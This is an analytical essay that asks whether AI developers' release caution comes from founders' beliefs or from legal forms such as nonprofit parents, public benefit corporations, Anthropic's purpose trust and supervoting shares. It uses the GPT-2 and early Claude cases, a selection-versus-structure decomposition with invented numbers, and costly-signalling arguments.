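# Founder Beliefs or Legal Form: What Explains Caution in AI Model Releases

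## Release caution and the legal forms of the main AI developers

A few companies build the most capable AI models, and each largely decides for itself when to release a new model, who may use it and which of its abilities to disable. Some have held models back because they thought a wide release would be dangerous. Some also have legal structures that are rare among technology companies. A charity controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and trustees with no financial stake choose most of the directors of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Lawmakers and investors could press other developers to adopt such structures, but this might change very little if the restraint comes from the people who set the structures up rather than from the structures themselves.

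A case from April 2026 shows why the effects of founder beliefs and legal form are hard to tell apart. Anthropic let only around 40 organisations use its new model, Mythos Preview, which was particularly strong at cybersecurity. Access was by invitation and for defensive work (Fortune, 2026). The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the power to elect a majority of the company's board, but outsiders can't tell from the restriction whether the trust mattered. Anthropic's founders already had strong views about AI safety when they came to the company, and they might have kept Mythos from the public under an ordinary board. Or they might have given way to customers and investors if shareholders had chosen all the directors.

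### What counts as release caution

Release caution means delaying, staging (widening access in steps), restricting or cancelling a model's release for stated safety reasons, when doing so requires the developer to give something up. The last condition is needed because a developer that postpones a model nobody was waiting for loses nothing, so its stated safety reasons are weak evidence of caution.

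The obvious measure of release caution is the number of weeks between the day a developer finishes a model and the day customers get it, but the starting date is hard to establish. Developers do not always publish it, and "finished" is vague because after the main training run they still test the model for safety, train it further to correct bad behaviour, and find enough computers to serve it.

Limits on access are easier to see because a developer has to tell people whether they may apply. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos through a named programme, Project Glasswing, whose partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. OpenAI made a similar decision in 2019, when it at first withheld its text generator GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to write convincing fake text.

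A developer can also release a model on time but with some of its abilities blocked. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a software directory entry that mostly repeats the company's own account, describes two Anthropic releases of 9 November 2026. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which lacks those safeguards. Both came out on the same day at the same price, so measuring caution only by weeks of delay would miss these restrictions.

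Cancelled releases are probably the strongest evidence of caution and the hardest to collect. Outsiders learn of a cancellation only if the developer announces it or an insider talks to the press. A count of cancellations therefore partly measures how open a company is, and a secretive developer that had dropped several models could still look reckless.

A developer's written safety policy is separate from its legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published safety commitments, appointed independent directors and set up committees with powers to intervene, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, thought it less clear whether these measures work. A safety policy sets out what a developer will do if a model turns out to be dangerous in some specified way. If no model ever meets the specification, even a very strict policy won't restrict a release, and the company that wrote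 the policy can usually rewrite it. A policy's effect also depends on who applies it. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of the charity that controls OpenAI can still halt a release. That power could influence executives who expect the committee to use it, but its existence does not show that it has ever changed a release date.

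Delays and gaps in a product range may also have commercial or technical causes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, the document it filed to sell shares to the public, that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators "in order to direct our compute [processing capacity] toward our research and safety priorities". A company with no interest in safety might make the same choice if it had too few chips, and the phrase "research and safety" does not specify how much of the freed capacity goes to each.

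The same difficulty affects measured delays. In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model twelve weeks after training, but for nine of those weeks it lacked the chips to serve customers. Its safety delay is at most three weeks, shorter than that of a rival that waited five weeks only to finish safety tests. Comparing only the total delays would wrongly rank the first developer as more cautious.

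Developers' stated reasons are of limited help in explaining their caution, because developers have an interest in giving flattering ones. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" also advertises the model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has warned investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is evidence that Anthropic reserves the right to give up opportunities out of caution, but not much evidence of how often it has done so.

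### Four legal forms

Legal form means the company type, share classes, charter and oversight bodies that determine who may make which decisions. Four arrangements matter for the large AI developers, and a company can combine several of them.

A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a business. Lawyers define a nonprofit by the non-distribution constraint, which lets it earn a profit but not pay it out to shareholders. The business may have ordinary investors, but the charity's directors are responsible for the charity's stated purpose and use their control of the business to pursue it.

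A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. The law professors in Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* regarded this as a weak constraint. Professor Dammann of the University of Texas pointed out that a company with a very broad public benefit can justify almost any decision as serving it. Professor Dorff of UCLA said the strength of the constraint depends on each company's private documents, which may contain robust mechanisms or hardly any.

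The PBC form seems to give directors some discretion. A Delaware court doctrine requires the board of an ordinary public company to sell to the highest bidder in certain conditions. Dammann was fairly confident that this doctrine does not bind a PBC, though nobody had yet tested the point in court. On this reading, a PBC's directors may hold a model back without breaching their duty to shareholders, but the form does not require them to. Owners can also drop the status. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and gave that up in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety.

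A purpose trust holds shares or voting rights to serve a stated aim rather than to profit named people. Anthropic's trust owns a single special share with no claim on the company's profits, and the trustees use it to elect and remove directors. They cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

Founder supervoting shares carry more votes than the shares sold to the public, often ten votes to one, so founders can sell most of a company and still hold a majority of the votes. These shares have become common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share.

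Unlike the other three forms, supervoting shares shield a company from its investors without committing it to a public purpose. They let a founder delay a model or rush one out over shareholders' objections. A mission-bound structure is a legal form, such as a nonprofit parent or a purpose trust, that gives a stated public purpose some protection against investors.

### Who controls each developer

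Two of the companies in the table have recently changed ownership. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and has since sold shares to the public. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes just before that sale. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

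Google and Meta, two older cases, gave their founders supervoting shares before they listed, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Mark Zuckerberg's part of the vote at Meta grew over time because early investors who also held such shares sold them (Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*). The table marks the legal form and voting terms as unconfirmed for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two younger companies that former OpenAI executives founded.

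| Developer (late 2026) | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who holds voting control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints and removes every director | The Foundation, through its power over the board; it owns 26% of the equity | Stokel-Walker |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC with a purpose trust | The trust elects four of seven directors; founders and public shareholders vote on the other three | The founders' joint company, with 50.1% on general matters | Stokel-Walker; Lichtenberg |
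| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a conventional for-profit company | Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent | Google's founders have supervoting shares; current percentage unconfirmed | Future of Life Institute; Mint |
| Meta | Conventional for-profit company | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, through supervoting shares; current percentage unconfirmed | Future of Life Institute; Wang and Binnie |
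| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas for-profit corporation | Holders of supervoting shares elect a majority; all shareholders together elect the rest | Elon Musk | SpaceX; Axios |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None |

Anthropic is unusual in having both a mission-bound structure and founder control. Its seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If there is no majority among them, Lichtenberg explains, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares.

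The listing also gave the founders more say over one board seat. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, investors holding preferred shares had until then elected one of the seven directors. That seat is now filled by a general vote, in which the founders have the majority. So if Anthropic holds back a model in 2027, for example, an observer could attribute the decision to the trust, which chooses most of the directors, or to the founders, who run the company and control most other votes.

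Nasdaq classes a firm as a "controlled company" when one holder dominates the election of directors, and excuses it from some of the usual governance requirements. SpaceX qualifies because of Musk's votes, whereas Anthropic qualifies because of the trust and has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

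The Foundation controls OpenAI, and no founder holds control through shares, though many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. OpenAI's row may need revising soon, because *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported in June that the company had filed confidentially to list its shares but had not decided when.

The people who elect a company's board do not necessarily decide whether it releases a model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate that Anthropic's executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The table therefore shows who could eventually replace the people in charge, but not who makes a given release decision.

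### Confounding and the two explanations

Suppose cyclists who wear helmets collide with cars less often than cyclists who do not. Helmets protect the head in a crash but do not prevent crashes. The difference probably arises because careful people tend to both buy helmets and slow down at junctions, so giving helmets to reckless cyclists would not make them ride more carefully. Carefulness is a confounder here, a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect and so creates a link between them.

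Founders' beliefs may explain both a developer's legal form and its caution, just as a rider's carefulness may explain both wearing a helmet and riding safely. People who fear what their models could do have a reason to set up a trust and a separate reason to hold models back, so the two would tend to appear together even if the trust did nothing. The analogy is unfair to trusts in one respect, because directors can order a halt, and a helmet has no such control over how someone rides. Settling whether trusts make developers more cautious therefore requires evidence as well as the analogy.

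The restraint added by a developer's legal structure is the difference between its caution under that structure and the caution the same leaders would show without it. Suppose a developer with a trust waits ten weeks before a release, and a conventional rival waits two. If the first developer's leaders would have waited nine weeks without the trust, the trust added one week, and something else caused the other seven weeks of the gap. Nobody can observe the nine-week figure, because the leaders never ran the same company at the same time without the trust.

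Founders' beliefs and their companies' legal structures overlap in practice. Altman helped design the OpenAI structure that let its directors fire him in 2023, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's charter while he worked there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Amodei was also at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, and he led Anthropic when it restricted Mythos. Both possible causes were present each time, since a nonprofit controlled OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic had its trust in 2026, so these cases don't show that the person matters more than the company.

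The selection explanation is that founders' prior beliefs lead them both to choose the structure and to act cautiously. The structural explanation is that the legal form makes a company more cautious than its leaders' own views would. Both could be partly true, even of a single company. Founders may choose a structure because they are already cautious, and years later, under more commercial pressure or with different people in charge, it may prevent something the company's leaders would otherwise have allowed.

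## The case that founders' beliefs explain both structure and caution

According to the selection explanation, founders believe before they start a company that advanced AI could do great harm and that competition will tempt developers to release models too early. They expect investors to add to the temptation, so they choose a legal form that keeps some power out of investors' hands. A few years later they have a finished model that worries them, and they hold it back. On this account they would have done the same under an ordinary board, because it was their worry about the model that led them to hold it back.

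The explanation fails if something other than founders' beliefs accounts for either the structure or the caution. Founders might adopt a trust mainly to please recruits or regulators, which would make it poor evidence of their beliefs. Or they might sincerely fear the technology at first but worry less once customers are waiting, in which case something else must explain any later delays.

Anthropic's founders set out their beliefs in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and they were not confident that it would go well. They also thought rapid progress might set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trace the trust to the founders' convictions, though all three were the company's outside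 lawyers on the project and so hardly neutral.

The founders' fear of AI led them to build powerful models as well as, sometimes, to hold them back. They thought serious safety research needed very large models, and that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. The selection explanation therefore requires founders who not only feared AI but would also wait longer than other founders to release a given model.

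Founders' beliefs can also affect release decisions through the choice of overseers. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing, and Anthropic wrote that it had wanted people with a deep understanding of AI's risks. The trustees now appoint their own successors but, according to Morley and colleagues, must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. If a trustee objects to a release, the objection will partly reflect what the founders wanted in a trustee. Anthropic did not expect many such objections, because it expected the trust to deal with extreme events and stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy.

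### Splitting the observed gap in two

A little notation makes the claim precise. Let D equal 1 for a developer with a mission-bound structure and 0 for a developer without one. Let Y(1) be the number of weeks for which a developer would delay a model if it had such a structure, and Y(0) the number of weeks for which the same developer, under the same leaders, would delay it without one. Both numbers exist for every developer, but outsiders only ever see one of them. E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among developers with". Then:

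E[Y(1) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + ( E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0] )

The left side is the observed gap, which is the average delay at developers with a structure minus the average delay at developers without one. The first term on the right is the average restraint that the structure adds at developers that have it. The term in the large brackets is selection, the difference in caution that the two groups would show if neither had a structure.

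The equation follows from subtracting E[Y(0) | D=1] from the observed gap and adding it back, so it holds whichever explanation is correct. The dispute is over the sizes of the two terms on the right-hand side, but both contain E[Y(0) | D=1], which nobody can observe.

An illustrative example shows how large the selection term can be. All its numbers are invented.

| Founders (illustrative) | Share of all founders | Delay without a structure | Share who adopt a structure | Weeks the structure adds |
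|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 10 weeks | 80% | 1 |
| Others | 50% | 2 weeks | 10% | 1 |

Out of 100 founders, 40 cautious ones and 5 others adopt a structure. Without it, these 45 would have delayed by an average of (40 × 10 + 5 × 2) / 45, or about 9.1 weeks. The structure adds a week, so their observed average is about 10.1 weeks. The other 55 founders, 10 of them cautious, delay by an average of (10 × 10 + 45 × 2) / 55, or about 3.5 weeks. The observed gap between the two groups is about 6.7 weeks. Selection accounts for 5.7 weeks of it and the structure for 1, so attributing the whole gap to the structure would overstate its effect almost sevenfold.

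The selection term of 5.7 weeks is the product of two differences. Cautious founders make up 89% of the adopters and 18% of the rest, a difference of 71 percentage points, and they would delay for 8 weeks longer than other founders. The term would be zero if both kinds of founder adopted structures at the same rate, or if they would all delay for the same time.

The two observed averages fit the opposite explanation equally well. Suppose every founder would delay by 3.5 weeks without a structure, and the structure adds 6.7 weeks. The averages would again be about 10.1 weeks at companies with a structure and 3.5 at those without one, but the structures would account for the entire difference. Comparing average delays can't show which explanation is right without some evidence about what the founders would have done without the structures.

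Selection can also hide an effect. If 10% of cautious founders and 80% of other founders adopted structures, perhaps because the other founders were under more suspicion, the average would be misleading. Developers with structures would release models about 4.7 weeks sooner than developers without them, even though each structure added a week of delay.

A law imposing structures on everyone could add meaningful restraint even where selection explains most of the gap. The added restraint in the equation is an average over developers that chose a structure, most of whom may have needed it least. If a structure in the example instead added nothing for cautious founders, who would wait anyway, and 5 weeks for the others, the average added restraint among adopters would be only about 0.6 weeks. Giving structures to the 55 remaining founders, however, would add about 4.1 weeks on average. This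 assumes that a structure works on founders who never wanted it. If they could fill it with their friends, the added restraint might be close to zero.

### GPT-2, 2019

There are too few leading AI developers for averages like these to mean much, so the order of events matters more. If people held a model back before they had a trust, the trust did not cause that decision.

In February 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It published a technical paper and a much smaller version instead. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said that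 it was not sure the decision was right and that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

In May 2019 OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, partly because many others could already train a system of about that strength. It also shared two larger versions with partners in AI and security. OpenAI released four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman et al. (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

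Three of the seven people who signed the February announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. It is less certain which of them did most to shape the decision. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a 2026 blog post by an outsider, attributes the release strategy to OpenAI's policy team, which Clark ran, and says Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model. The blogger had earlier credited Dario Amodei with the decision but withdrew the claim. The post is a weak source, though Clark's name on the announcement is consistent with its account. The decision was evidently not made by one person, but which of the two men pressed harder for restraint hardly matters to the selection explanation, since both became founders of Anthropic.

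The announcement mentions no vote or instruction from OpenAI's board. It does quote the company's charter, in which OpenAI had said almost a year earlier that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. Dario Amodei wrote most of that charter, so he helped make both the commitment and the decision. Someone who thinks structure explains caution could still argue that the written commitment worked as intended. The charter may have helped Amodei and Clark persuade colleagues, but it can't be the origin of Amodei's concern.

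It is also unclear whether withholding GPT-2 was an act of caution at all. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discussed accusations that OpenAI was seeking hype. Years later, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Marcus called Anthropic's handling of Mythos a repeat of the same routine. OpenAI presented GPT-2 as research and had no GPT-2 product to postpone, so withholding it cost little revenue, and it brought a lot of attention. But it also made OpenAI less open, which mattered to a laboratory that had been publishing its work.

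Marcus's reading does little to support the structural explanation, because if the same few people repeated a publicity routine at two companies, their habits still explain the conduct better than the legal form does. His reading does cast doubt on the claim that they acted from fear. To answer it, defenders of the selection explanation need a case in which the same people held a model back without telling anyone.

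### Claude, 2022

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. By the spring of 2022, their new company had trained a first version of Claude, and it chose to use the model for safety research rather than deploy it publicly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. When Anthropic disclosed its decision in March 2023, it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

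No trustee can have required the delay, because in 2022 Anthropic was still working on the trust's legal design and considering whom to appoint. The company created the trust's special shares in 2023, at the close of its third large funding round, and the trustees elected their first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024, as Time reported.

The hype objection is also weaker here. Anthropic did not announce in the spring of 2022 that it had a model too dangerous to share, so it gained no publicity from the delay while it lasted. The later disclosure may have been good publicity, since it came just as the company was starting to sell Claude, and Anthropic is the source for both the delay and the reason for it. But a company that wanted attention would probably have chosen a more public method.

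It is harder to say what the founders thought they were giving up. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that there is "a very clear economic advantage" to having the best model on the market for longer. The founders made their decision before ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot, so they may have thought they were giving up a modest advantage, though it looks enormous in hindsight because ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. Anthropic also did not report finding that this version of Claude was dangerous. The reasons it gave were its research priorities and the need for care in demonstrating new capabilities. A small company might also have lacked the staff to launch a product.

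Still, the reasoning resembles the GPT-2 decision in that both developers considered what their release would add to what already existed. In May 2019 OpenAI released a larger model partly because others could already build something similar, and Clark co-wrote the update explaining this. In 2023 Anthropic released Claude once the public state of the art had come closer to it. Such reasoning is fairly common among people who worry about AI, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic's founders brought it with them from OpenAI, but it is what one would expect if they had.

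This reasoning also makes their caution depend on their rivals. In the illustrative example, a cautious founder waits ten weeks whatever anyone else does. Founders who think like Anthropic's might wait a year if nobody is close behind them and two weeks if a competitor has just released something similar. A comparison between developers would then have to account for how far ahead each one was, as well as its founders and legal form.

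### What the legal forms of the time could have done

The main objection to the timing evidence is that neither company was a conventional business when it held back its model. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2. It had no shareholders to complain that it wasn't selling the model, so its structure may have made restraint easy without its directors having to do anything.

A nonprofit with a safety mission also attracts people who care about safety. Most of the seven who signed the announcement joined OpenAI after its founding. If the legal form helped recruit them, their caution at OpenAI was partly an effect of that form, even though the beliefs were their own. The selection explanation is about founders, but in 2019 the Amodeis and Clark were employees.

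So the GPT-2 release is consistent with both explanations, but it does help to date the beliefs. Two years before they chose a legal form for their own company, three of Anthropic's founders put their names to an argument for holding back a model, so the idea can't have come from that legal form.

Anthropic's decision to keep Claude back in 2022 is more informative, though the company was already a public benefit corporation. Israel told Time that this legal form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". That flexibility could explain why the founders felt safe from lawsuits when they kept Claude back, but not why they wanted to, because a board with the same flexibility could have launched Claude instead.

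The plan for the trust also predates 2023. Anthropic disclosed that the documents for its first large funding round in 2021 already included an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, which was not due to elect a director until 2023. A planned structure can influence conduct before it takes effect, because executives may avoid decisions their future overseers would dislike, and investors who would object to delays may invest elsewhere.

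The effect on executives was probably small. The committee's first director had not yet been chosen, and Anthropic had not decided who would sit on the committee. It would have been strange for the founders to hold back a model in 2022 out of deference to people they had not yet chosen, under a plan they had written themselves.

The effect on investors is harder to dismiss. Anyone who bought shares in the 2021 round had agreed to documents that promised an independent committee with a say over the board. These investors may have been unusually patient, and ordinary ones might have resisted the founders more. If so, the planned structure contributed to the delay by keeping out shareholders who would have fought it. No public record shows an investor pressing Anthropic to launch Claude in 2022, so it is unclear whether keeping them out was necessary.

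The evidence shows only that a developer can hold back a model without trustees who have the power to choose directors, as Anthropic did before it had any. It doesn't show that founders' beliefs would be enough in a conventional company, since neither case took place in one. The two cases also involve some of the same people, so they are closer to one observation than to two.

Anthropic also had much less to lose by waiting in 2022 than it does now. It had no paying Claude customers who would leave if the next version came late, and no public shareholders. Founders who waited then might not wait in 2026, and a trust that had nothing to do with the 2022 delay might matter now. The timing evidence supports the selection explanation for a young company, but it gets weaker as the company's situation becomes less like Anthropic's in 2022.

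### Structure as a costly signal

In one version of the selection explanation, the structure is useful to founders even though it never changes a decision. Recruits, customers and officials want to know which founders take the risks seriously. Any founder can claim to, but giving trustees power over the board is more convincing evidence.

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked out the condition under which such signals are informative, and *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* applies it to job applicants. A credential is evidence of ability because able people can acquire it more easily than others can. Similarly, a trust is evidence that an AI developer's founder is cautious only if adopting it is harder for an incautious founder than for a cautious one.

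It plausibly does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being believed is worth 5 units of money to any founder. A cautious founder expects to agree with the trustees about nearly every release, so the trust costs her only 2 units in legal fees and slower fundraising. An incautious founder expects the trustees to block launches he wants, so it would cost him 9. She adopts the trust because she gains 3 units, and he declines because he would lose 4. Outsiders can then tell the two apart by their legal forms. The trustees never have to intervene, because the only founder who appointed any would have waited without them. In the equation, the added restraint is zero and selection accounts for the whole gap.

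In this version, the trust works as a signal only because the trustees could stop an incautious founder, which deters him from adopting it. If they had no real power, he might lose only 1 unit by adopting the trust instead of 9. He would then adopt it too, and it would no longer distinguish him from the cautious founder. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send the signal without the conduct that is supposed to go with it.

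A quiet board of trustees is therefore very hard to interpret. The trustees may be quiet because they are powerless, because the founders agree with them, or because the founders drop risky plans that they expect the trustees to reject. The trust adds restraint only in the last case, but outsiders would see the same thing in all three.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, is the best-known attempt to apply this way of thinking to AI developers. Published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it was written mainly for policymakers who need to judge the intentions of governments and companies. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down or fails to follow through.

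Imbrie, Daniels and Toner described four ways to make a signal costly. A developer can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can accept sunk costs, which it incurs from the start, by building testing facilities, for example. It can take on installment costs, which fall due in the future, such as those of agreeing to lasting verification of its systems. It can also accept reducible costs, which come up front but can be partly recovered later, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

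One of the paper's three case studies covers private companies and the release of language models. According to the paper, Anthropic waited to release Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, which showed that it did not want to join the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes this passage. The paper counts the revenue that Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. Fortune (2024) reported that, by Toner's account, the comparison enraged Altman while she was on OpenAI's board.

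Their claim goes somewhat beyond Anthropic's own explanation, which was about using Claude for research. The delay was also a poor signal at the time. In 2022 the public did not know that Anthropic had a model to withhold, so outsiders could learn nothing from the delay until the company described it in 2023. In retrospect, the secrecy makes the delay better evidence of the founders' conviction.

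The paper's example was a delay, not a legal form, so applying it to trusts takes an extra step. A delay is itself cautious conduct, and a developer can fake it only by exaggerating how early its model was ready. A trust is only a promise of such conduct, and how convincing it is depends on the terms. Anthropic made a real concession by giving disinterested trustees the right to choose most of the board. But the company picked the first trustees, and Morley and colleagues note that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent. An incautious founder could accept such a trust more easily than one that nobody could amend, so it is weaker evidence of what its founders believed.

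The CSET definition also partly supports the structural explanation. In Spence's account, a signal reveals what someone is like and need not change what they do. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner require that the sender lose something by backing down, so a developer that has sent the signal has a new reason to keep its word. Founders who set up a trust to show their sincerity would look like hypocrites if they later overrode it, and some might delay a model for that reason alone. The delay would then be partly an effect of the structure, even though the founders adopted it only to be believed.

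Founders' beliefs can also change after they choose a structure. A trust they designed in 2021, when their company had no products, is evidence of what they believed then, but whether they release a model in 2026 depends on what they believe after years of competing for customers and with large fortunes in company shares. The selection explanation works only if the early beliefs have lasted. The trust's survival doesn't show that they have, because founders may keep a trust they regret if removing it would be too embarrassing.

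## The case that trusts, boards and charters add restraint

Founders whose worries have faded might release models they would once have held back. According to the structural explanation, a trust, a board or a charter can prevent some of these releases and delay or narrow others against the leaders' wishes. It could do this in four ways, each of which works only under certain conditions.

The most obvious way these structures could add restraint is by letting overseers, meaning the directors, trustees or committee members whose task is to protect the mission, stop a release or remove the leaders who insist on it. This works only if the overseers disagree with the leaders about a particular model and can overrule them.

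A legal form might also protect leaders who want to delay a release from investors who want them to launch. It adds restraint this way only if the leaders do want to wait and the investors would otherwise have forced a launch.

Founders might use the structure to bind themselves. In the early years, when they lose little by waiting, they give up a power that they expect to misuse once they are rich and under pressure. This works only if they can't take the power back when they are tempted to.

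Lastly, the structure might outlast the founders. A founder who would never have released a dangerous model can retire, and her successor may be less cautious. The structure will then help only if the overseers still believe in the mission and have a real say in who runs the company.

### Protection from lawsuits and from votes

If directors of an ordinary company hold back a profitable model, shareholders can vote them out or sue them. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of the trust's design, starts from these two kinds of accountability.

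The PBC form gives directors some protection from lawsuits, for example when they turn down a takeover offer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this to the Associated Press with Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said the offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

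But companies receive takeover offers far less often than they decide when to launch a product. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts already give ordinary directors a lot of freedom over everyday decisions. If an ordinary board postponed a model for two months of tests and was sued, it would probably win, since it could argue that a disaster would be bad for business. So the PBC form seems to add most when leaders turn down a buyer and rather little when they postpone a launch.

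The PBC form also does little to make incautious directors wait. Under section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a PBC director meets the duty to balance profit against the other interests if the decision was informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A director can own shares in the company and still count as disinterested. A board that read the safety reports and released the model anyway would usually meet this standard.

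Few people can sue the board over how it balances competing interests. Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can bring such a lawsuit. If the company is listed, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Customers can't sue under this section, nor can members of the public whom a model might harm.

$2 million is a low threshold for a company of Anthropic's size. A pension fund worried about safety could easily meet it, but the trust probably could not, because its one share has no claim on profits and so has hardly any market value. The founders could also meet it, as Financial Express lists more than 240 million shares for each of them, some of them as options, but such a lawsuit would challenge their own decisions.

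Protection from shareholder votes is more useful to cautious leaders. Because Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote, public shareholders can't replace directors whom the founders want to keep. If the founders decided to delay a model release by a year, public shareholders could only complain or sell their shares.

### When beliefs and legal form need each other

A shield does nothing for leaders who want to launch. The delays in this table are invented.

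| Leaders (illustrative) | Delay without a shield | Delay with a shield | Weeks the shield adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: want to wait 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 7 |
| Others: want to wait 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 0 |

In this example, investors tolerate a delay of at most three weeks if the developer has no shield. A developer with incautious leaders and no shield waits two weeks. Cautious leaders alone add one week, a shield alone adds nothing, and the two together add eight. Seven of those eight weeks therefore depend on having both.

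Those seven weeks cannot be divided between the beliefs and the legal form, since removing either one would remove all seven. Economists call such things complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. For shielding, then, asking whether founders or structures explain caution can pose a false choice. The seven weeks still count as added restraint, because the same leaders would have given in without the shield. But a regulator who saw this and imposed a shield on the incautious developer would get no extra caution.

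Blocking, unlike shielding, helps most at companies with reckless leaders, because overseers have nothing to block when leaders would have waited anyway. Founders are therefore likely to choose a structure that shields them at the companies where it helps most, but likely to refuse one that blocks them where it would help most.

The shield's practical importance depends on the three-week figure. If investors would have accepted ten weeks, the shield adds nothing for cautious leaders either. Investors in AI developers may well be more patient than the example assumes, particularly if they read warnings about safety before buying their shares.

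### What it takes to block a release

Four things have to happen before overseers can stop a release that the leaders want. The overseers must judge the risk unacceptable when the leaders do not (J). They must know enough, early enough, to act (K). They must have the power to stop the release (S). And they must withstand the reaction from staff, investors and customers for long enough that the decision holds (W). The chance that they block any given release is:

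P(block) = P(J) × P(K | J) × P(S | J, K) × P(W | J, K, S)

With invented values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the overseers would block 2.5% of releases. Raising any one of the last three values to 1 would double that share, but stronger powers would not raise it above 20%, because the overseers object to only 20% of releases.

The vertical bars mean that each probability is conditional on the earlier events. Overseers might hear about 80% of all releases in time but only half of those they would object to, because executives who expect an argument have a reason to brief them late. The formula needs 0.5 here, and using 0.8 would give 4%, which is too high. The last factor has a similar problem, since overseers may withstand criticism quite well over small matters but much less well when they have just halted the company's most valuable product.

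A block rate of 2.5% would be very hard to detect. With four large releases a year, treated as independent, the chance of a year without a block is 0.975⁴, or about 90%, compared with 100% if the overseers were powerless. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing from one year without a block. Even over ten years, the chance of seeing no block is about 36%.

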